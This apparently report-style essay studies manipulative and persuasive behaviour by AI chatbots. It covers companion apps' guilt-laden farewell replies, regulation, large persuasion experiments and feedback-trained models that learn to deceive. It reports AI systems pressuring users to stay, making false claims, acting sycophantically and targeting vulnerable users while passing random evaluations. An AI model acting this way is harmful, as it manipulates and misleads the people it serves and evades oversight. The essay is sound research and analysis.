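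The ratings of the imaginary app show why the hint is attractive to a company. People recognised all five replies as more manipulative than the plain one. Restraint and emotional neglect made them more likely to say they would leave the app or criticise it, but the hint did not. These are stated intentions about an app that doesn't exist, so the real damage to a company could be larger or smaller. Still, a developer who watched only engagement and complaints would probably drop restraint and emotional neglect and keep the hint. A list compiled from complaints would then be likely to miss the hint.

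### Matching the replies to older lists

Most of the six categories have a relative in one of the older inventories.

| Farewell tactic | Closest older entry | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Appeal to guilt | It barely accuses the user of anything |
| Fear of missing out | Scarcity, or Marwell and Schmitt's promise | The chatbot could make the same offer tomorrow |
| Emotional neglect | Marwell and Schmitt's altruism ("do it for my sake") | The request makes sense only if the user thinks the chatbot cares about her |
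| Pressure to respond | Nagging, in India's guidelines on dark patterns | A single message can be enough |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The EU ban on doorstep sellers who ignore a request to leave | The user is the one trying to leave |
| Restraint | The EU ban on making customers feel that they cannot leave the premises | There are no premises, and the restraint is fictional |

Fear of missing out only partly matches scarcity. One chatbot said it had taken a selfie and asked whether the user wanted to see it. The message aroused curiosity by withholding information, without suggesting that anything was running out. Neither Cialdini's seven principles nor Marwell and Schmitt's 16 techniques include curiosity.

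The legal entries are the most similar to the last two tactics because they also concern leaving. Most of the other lists have little to do with leaving. A radio speaker of the 1930s did not know when a listener switched off, and a newspaper article can't respond when someone stops reading. A salesman sees his customer leave, but by then the customer has usually decided whether to buy. A companion app, by contrast, can earn money from every extra minute the user stays.

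Cialdini probably didn't encounter expressed hurt as a sales tactic while training with salesmen, because a stranger selling vacuum cleaners would sound absurd if he said he existed solely for his customer. The tactic is believable only when the speaker has some claim to be loved or missed. Companion apps establish that claim in advance by presenting the chatbot as a friend or partner.

Psychologists who studied couples did list tactics of this kind. In 1987, David Buss and his colleagues published a list of six, based partly on couples' reports: charm, reason, coercion, the silent treatment, regression (such as whining or sulking) and debasement (lowering oneself to get one's way). People used coercion and the silent treatment more often to stop someone from doing something than to get them to start. "No, you're not going" fits that pattern, and "I need you" partly resembles both regression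 and debasement. Of the six, a companion app has the least reason to use the silent treatment, because a chatbot that stops replying can't hold a user's attention.

Counsellors who work with abused partners also have lists. The best known is the Power and Control Wheel, which a programme in Duluth, Minnesota, drew up in the 1980s from women's accounts of abuse. It includes making a partner feel guilty and cutting her off from other people. The wheel describes a pattern of behaviour over months or years, so one clingy message would not be enough to apply it. Some of Jessie's users still compared it to an abusive partner, including one who wrote on Reddit that the chatbot reminded him of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left.

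An evaluator drawing on these lists would need to check whether a chatbot tries to isolate users from other people, as well as whether it pleads with them to stay. A companion that often tells a user her friends don't understand her may do more harm than one that asks her to stay another minute, even if the first always lets her leave.

### Attachment, dependence and benefit

People become attached to companion chatbots. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their chatbots. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted with something like grief. Attachment this strong makes a chatbot's pleas more forceful than Jessie's could be, though the attachment isn't harmful in itself.

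Companions can also relieve loneliness, according to a one-week study that De Freitas and colleagues cite. In it, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day, and the researchers attributed the relief largely to people feeling heard. A week is too short to show whether the relief lasts or whether people begin to neglect their friends.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in 2025 while they used ChatGPT every day. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants decided how long to talk. Heavy use may therefore have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The two studies are compatible, since a conversation with a chatbot can comfort someone in the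 moment and still replace time with friends. ChatGPT is also not a companion app, so the effects of one may be stronger or weaker.

More worryingly, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. This figure is harder to interpret because a single survey can't show whether they felt that way before they had a chatbot.

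None of this evidence isolates the effect of the farewell tactics. To measure it, researchers would have to give some users a companion that pleads with them to stay and others an equally friendly one that lets them leave, then compare the two groups after several months.

### When users want warmth

Companies can reply that people choose companions for their warmth, and that a friend who didn't mind being left would be a poor friend. Some evidence supports this. Most of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed resisted patterns they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them when they were comforting or entertaining. Many users were unhappy when ByteDance and Alibaba announced in July 2026 that they would remove user-created companions from their main apps, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026).

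Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, accept that companion chatbots can help people but argue that the companies behind them exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a product. Both claims can be true of the same user. For example, a widower may enjoy the chatbot's company every evening while paying a firm that profits from his isolation.

The farewell experiments help separate warmth from manipulation. Jessie's plain reply, "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day", was warm without pressing people to stay. Adding the hint about one more thing raised people's average curiosity rating from about 51 to 68 out of 100, but the average for how much they expected to enjoy the conversation stayed at about 57. So people did not stay longer simply because they expected to enjoy it more.

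A chatbot can reply warmly and still accept a goodbye. "I enjoyed this, talk tomorrow" expresses affection without making the user responsible for the chatbot's feelings. An evaluator could also ask users the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed in the conversation. That would be a better test than how long they stayed, though a dependent user might say yes out of attachment.

Role-play is harder to judge, because someone who creates a possessive vampire character has asked for lines like "No, you're not going" and isn't deceived by them. The app could reasonably let the vampire protest within the story, as long as the protests stop when the user makes clear that she is really leaving.

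### Rules for companion services

China has gone furthest in regulating users' relationships with chatbots. Its interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover chatbots that simulate a personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or education. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that Article 8 bans emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights and interests. The article also bans excessively catering to users and inducing dependence or addiction.

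One clause may determine how far the ban on dependence reaches. As worded in a Chinese newspaper report, 郭's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), the entry ends with harm to the user's real relationships. If that harm is a condition of the ban, a regulator would have to show that the user had drifted away from real people as well as become attached to the chatbot, which would be much harder than reading a transcript.

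A separate rule requires providers to offer easy ways to exit, including typed keywords, and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. They must not obstruct the user "through continued interaction". Xinhua also reports mandatory reminders after two hours of continuous use and pop-up messages when a user shows signs of dependence. Minors may not have virtual partners or family members.

The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. But the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that the two largest platforms closed their custom personas on the day the measures took effect, after ten days' notice. Lv reports that ByteDance and Alibaba blamed uncertainty about the rules. The law was meant to protect people from becoming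 attached to chatbots, but the closures caused some users to lose companions they were already attached to.

California took a narrower approach in SB 243, a law on companion chatbots enacted in October 2025. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* summarises its main duties. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI and publish a protocol for preventing content about self-harm. When they know that a user is a minor, they must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year on how they prevent self-harm. None of these duties mentions guilt, pleading or induced dependence.

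In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares a draft of the Chinese measures with the laws of California and New York. She argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let adults decide what sort of relationship they want, and intervene only for extreme dangers such as suicide. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable within the relationship. It protects them from more dangers, but officials have to decide how much affection for a machine is excessive.

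The exit rule avoids most of that problem because it covers what the provider does after a user asks to leave. In California, a companion could tell an adult "I exist solely for you, please don't leave" without breaching the duties above, as long as the operator had made clear that it was an AI. In China, the same reply would probably obstruct the user's exit, and arguably so would the friendlier hint about one more thing. Providers might argue that "I'm heading off now" is conversation and not a request to close the service. It would be hard to argue that goodbyes are too difficult to detect, since De Freitas and colleagues found thousands of them with a list of 60 expressions.

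## Sources of machine persuasion outside the lists

Much of what makes a chatbot persuasive may not be a technique that is easy to find in a transcript once named, as a companion chatbot's pleas are. The largest experiments so far suggest that persuasiveness depends on how many factual claims a model makes and how its developers trained it, and neither factor appears in the older lists.

### Separating size, training and instructions

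The main evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults discuss politics with 19 language models. The three experiments had 76,977 participants, or 42,357 individuals once repeat participants are counted only once. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

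A model might be persuasive because of its size, its developer's training, its instructions or what it knows about the user. Commercial models differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show the effect of size alone. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave open models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters the same extra training in conversation. They found that the larger of these models were reliably more persuasive, but found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among the commercial models.

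The researchers then tried two ways of training models to persuade. Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. The other method used a separate reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This method made a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

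The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Five others told it to provide facts and evidence, tell stories, show that other people agreed, appeal to the user's moral values, or listen carefully before arguing. Of the last two, one told it to use a mixture of debating methods, and the other let it choose freely among all the strategies.

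| What changed | Change in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing to build an open model, with the same later training | +1.8 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | +2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Prompt to provide facts instead of the basic prompt | +2.3 |
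| Information about the user | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from OpenAI's later training. The difference is slightly larger than the 3.2 points that the researchers' overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so we can't tell from the comparison which part of the training was responsible.

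The prompt to provide facts raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Prompts to appeal to moral values or to listen first were significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt, although psychologists had good reasons to expect both to work. Hackenburg and colleagues limit this result to language models. A person who listens sympathetically may be more convincing than a chatbot that does the same.

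### More facts and more false ones

To find out why some conditions worked better, the researchers used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 fact-checkable claims. Prompts that produced the most claims also tended to be the most persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Changes in training followed the same pattern. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

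This is good evidence that facts matter, but the researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and telling a model to provide evidence may also make it sound more confident or write more. The average correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the prompts was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so its size is very uncertain.

Software with access to a search engine rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Accuracy was lower in many of the most persuasive conditions. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

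The researchers also identified the combinations of model, prompt and training that should persuade best, and checked how they had done:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one false claim in an average conversation and seven in the most persuasive ones.

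The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of true ones it can recall.

Suppose a chatbot defends the bus scheme from the invented newspaper passage above. It says that the same scheme cut journey times in the next town by 18%, reduced asthma admissions by 12% and raised shop takings by 4%. The asthma figure is made up. An LLM judge checking this reply for the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted would find no guilt, fear, urgency or social pressure. Miller would have called the false figure card stacking.

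The reply could still count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which covers more than the cues do, because it misrepresents information. Evaluators could reduce this gap by reporting how many claims a model makes and how many are false. This looks feasible, since the automatic accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. However, these counts would not detect a chatbot that chose only the true facts that helped its case.

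### Changing opinions and collecting signatures

Facts seem to matter less for what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether chatbots could get British adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who discussed a non-political topic with a chatbot.

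That experiment compared eight strategies. Providing facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Gradually asking for more commitment added 20.6 points, and helping people plan how they would act added 21.2. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added 23.7. In each experiment, a condition's effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with its effect on signing.

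These results give the older inventories some support. One of the eight strategies, asking for gradually more commitment, resembles the foot-in-the-door technique. Another, getting people to imagine regretting inaction, is close to what Marwell and Schmitt called negative self-feeling. But all eight strategies worked, and the best and worst were only 7.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to talk to the chatbot at all may be harder than choosing the right technique.

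They also found that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing was mostly among people who did. This may explain why facts helped change opinions but did not help get signatures. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons doesn't need another argument, but she may need a reason to sign now.

### Does it help to know the user?

Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from personal information, partly because they have compared different things.

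In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular psychological traits. They requested one iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants compared the two and later completed a personality test. Extraverts tended to prefer the advertisement written for extraverts. The researchers found similar matches for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

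An extravert might prefer an extraverted advertisement to a quiet one only because the quiet one puts her off, so comparing the two doesn't show that a matching advertisement works better than an ordinary one. Matz and colleagues tested a matching advertisement against an ordinary one in their last study, and they regard the result as further evidence for personalisation.

These studies mostly measured how people rated the messages. In one experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion said they would pay $33 more for the iPhone after seeing the advertisement tailored to extraverts. In a stricter experiment, where each participant saw only one version, people still rated the version that matched their personality as more effective, but matching made no significant difference to what they said they would pay. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap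 in recent studies of charity chatbots, where changing the chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in opinion instead. Salvi, who also led the bookselling experiment, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds than an uninformed human opponent of moving the participant closer to its side. Leaving out debates in which the two were equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812).

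This compares an informed machine with an uninformed person, so it can't show how much the information helped. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it. The original article called the difference between the two significant, but it contained a calculation error. *Author Correction* (2026), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, puts the gain in odds at 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data are consistent with a large benefit or none.

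The 81.2% figure is easy to misuse. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. The paper describes it as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data" but doesn't mention that this persuader was human.

In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages were no more persuasive when a language model tailored them to people's demographic details. Teeny and Matz objected that the experiment had used simple demographics instead of rich psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that party, race, age and gender strongly affect political attitudes, and that campaigns can get this information. They added that they had measured changes in attitude directly, but agreed that their result did not rule out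 gains from better models or richer data.

The experiments with 76,977 participants used richer data. Every personalised version used the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and the specially trained versions also used nine more details, such as ideology and trust in AI. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

| Study | Compared with | What researchers measured | Result |
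|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Mostly messages for people with other traits | Ratings and stated willingness to pay | Matching messages usually got higher ratings, with mixed results for payment |
| Salvi and colleagues | Human debaters, and GPT-4 without personal information | Change in agreement after a debate | A clear gain over people, but not over uninformed GPT-4 |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Messages without tailoring | Change in attitude | No detectable gain |
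| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same methods without personal information | Agreement after a conversation | A gain of 0.43 points |

The most precise estimate is therefore that personal information helps a little, at least in short political conversations. It may have helped GPT-4 more in the debates because the model's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments well instead of trying many.

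These comparisons also don't measure how well a chatbot adapts as it talks, so a small benefit from a profile doesn't show that adapting to the user is unimportant. A model with no profile can still respond to what the user writes, for example by turning the argument to housing if she complains about her rent. In the large experiments, a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 had an effect of 6.9 points, and a conversation with the model had an effect 3.6 points larger. Some of that gain may come from responding to the user, although the conversation also gave the model space for more arguments.

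### Tactics learned from feedback

A developer who tells a model to use guilt has already thought of that tactic. In reward-based training, the developer only has to define success. If success means that users approve of the reply, the model may learn any tactic that wins approval, including ones that nobody has named.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn positive feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

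An evaluator could easily miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable and an evaluator tests the model with 50 users chosen at random, there is about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none of them is vulnerable. It takes roughly 150 users to reduce that chance to 5%. Even if every reply to vulnerable users contained a manipulative cue, the model's overall cue rate might be only 2%, which looks harmless. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often training on real feedback has this result.

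The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built offers some evidence from real people, although it predicted changes of opinion rather than approval. Its developers did not tell it to favour facts, but the replies it chose for open models contained more claims, and a slightly larger share of those claims were false. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train the persuaders themselves. Even small models became significantly more persuasive in environments built from records of people persuading each other, but these results may not predict how the models would do in new conversations.

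Sycophancy is the tactic researchers most often blame on training with human feedback. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies and a reward model learns which kind they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people tend to prefer replies that share their assumptions, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly in itself. Further training then makes the chatbot agree more, even when the user's assumption is false.

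There is evidence for the first step. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

However, a model may be sycophantic before preference training begins. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at every major stage of training with three measures of sycophancy. Sycophancy was usually well established by the time the models had learned from general text and from examples of how to follow instructions. Zehr concludes that preference training is probably not the main cause. Preference training could still make sycophancy worse, and its role could be different in commercial products, since the study tested only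 open models. Even so, developers can't expect to remove sycophancy just by collecting better feedback.

Flattery and sycophancy are both on the 2024 map, so a model trained on feedback doesn't always learn a new technique. They can still be hard to recognise. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also cites a study in which 11 models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. Suppose a woman asks whether she was right to leave her brother's wedding early, and the chatbot says she was. This could be honest advice. An evaluator would have reason to suspect sycophancy only after asking the same question as the brother and finding that the chatbot agreed with him too, a comparison that a judge reading one reply at a time can't make.

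### Against debaters and canvassers

Most of these experiments compared one version of a model with another. In a June 2026 preprint, later revised as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 debaters, four of them world champions; 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company; and people selected through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best persuaders could win £1,000.

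They all argued by text with people who did not know whether their partner was human. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| People selected through the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
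| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but the gain in persuasion was not statistically significant.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it could deliver. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. People's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell more than their ratings of how well the AI understood them.

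This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers deliberately changed the AI's output. But they changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The tie also slightly overstates how well the limited AI did against the coached debaters, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and theirs averaged 4.7, which gave it more chances to make its case. The debaters could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting, which may have made them slower than they would be in ordinary work.

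Whether this sort of persuasion is rational depends on why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without evaluating them. Exploiting that mental shortcut could count as manipulation under the 2024 definition even if every claim were true. The data can't distinguish these explanations, but two findings are discouraging. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how often it had.

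In the last experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' company had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by 21p. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, which differs from supplying facts about a political issue, so this result doesn't contradict the petition experiments.

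Most of the effect on opinions did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a doctor or an old friend might do much better than a debating champion.

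### Advantages without a human equivalent

A well-briefed barrister also has the advantages of knowledge and speed, though to a lesser degree than a machine. A company with a popular chatbot could also draw on stored memories about millions of users, hold vast numbers of conversations at once, and test small changes in wording across them. These advantages would be new for a single persuader, but the experiments described here provide much less evidence about them than about knowledge and speed.

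| Advantage | Closest human precedent | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An expert advocate | Prompts to provide facts increased changes of opinion, but nobody varied knowledge alone |
| Speed | A quick writer or talker | Limiting speed and length together removed the AI's lead over coached debaters |
| Testing at scale | Campaigns that test advertisements | A reward model trained on 56,283 conversations improved persuasion, especially for open models |
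| Simultaneous conversations | A large team of canvassers | The same models could talk to many people, but nobody tested whether this made each conversation more persuasive |
| Memory across millions of users | A company's customer records | Not tested |

The ability to hold many conversations at once matters mainly because it lets a model reach more people. The canvassers who competed against AI had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The models in the 2025 experiments held more than 91,000 persuasive conversations in about five months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive it is. They also note that people outside a paid survey may not want to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a machine.

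These experiments also don't show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might grow tired of the arguments. A one-off experiment with a written profile also can't reproduce a chatbot that remembers which arguments failed and avoids repeating them.

The reward model is the closest these studies come to learning from a large number of users, but its 56,283 conversations are few compared with those of a popular chatbot. Suppose that, over a million sales conversations, asking about a customer's children just after she had refused twice raised a company's sales by 1%. A model could learn to do this without anyone at the company describing the tactic, and someone reading the transcript would see only a friendly question about her family.
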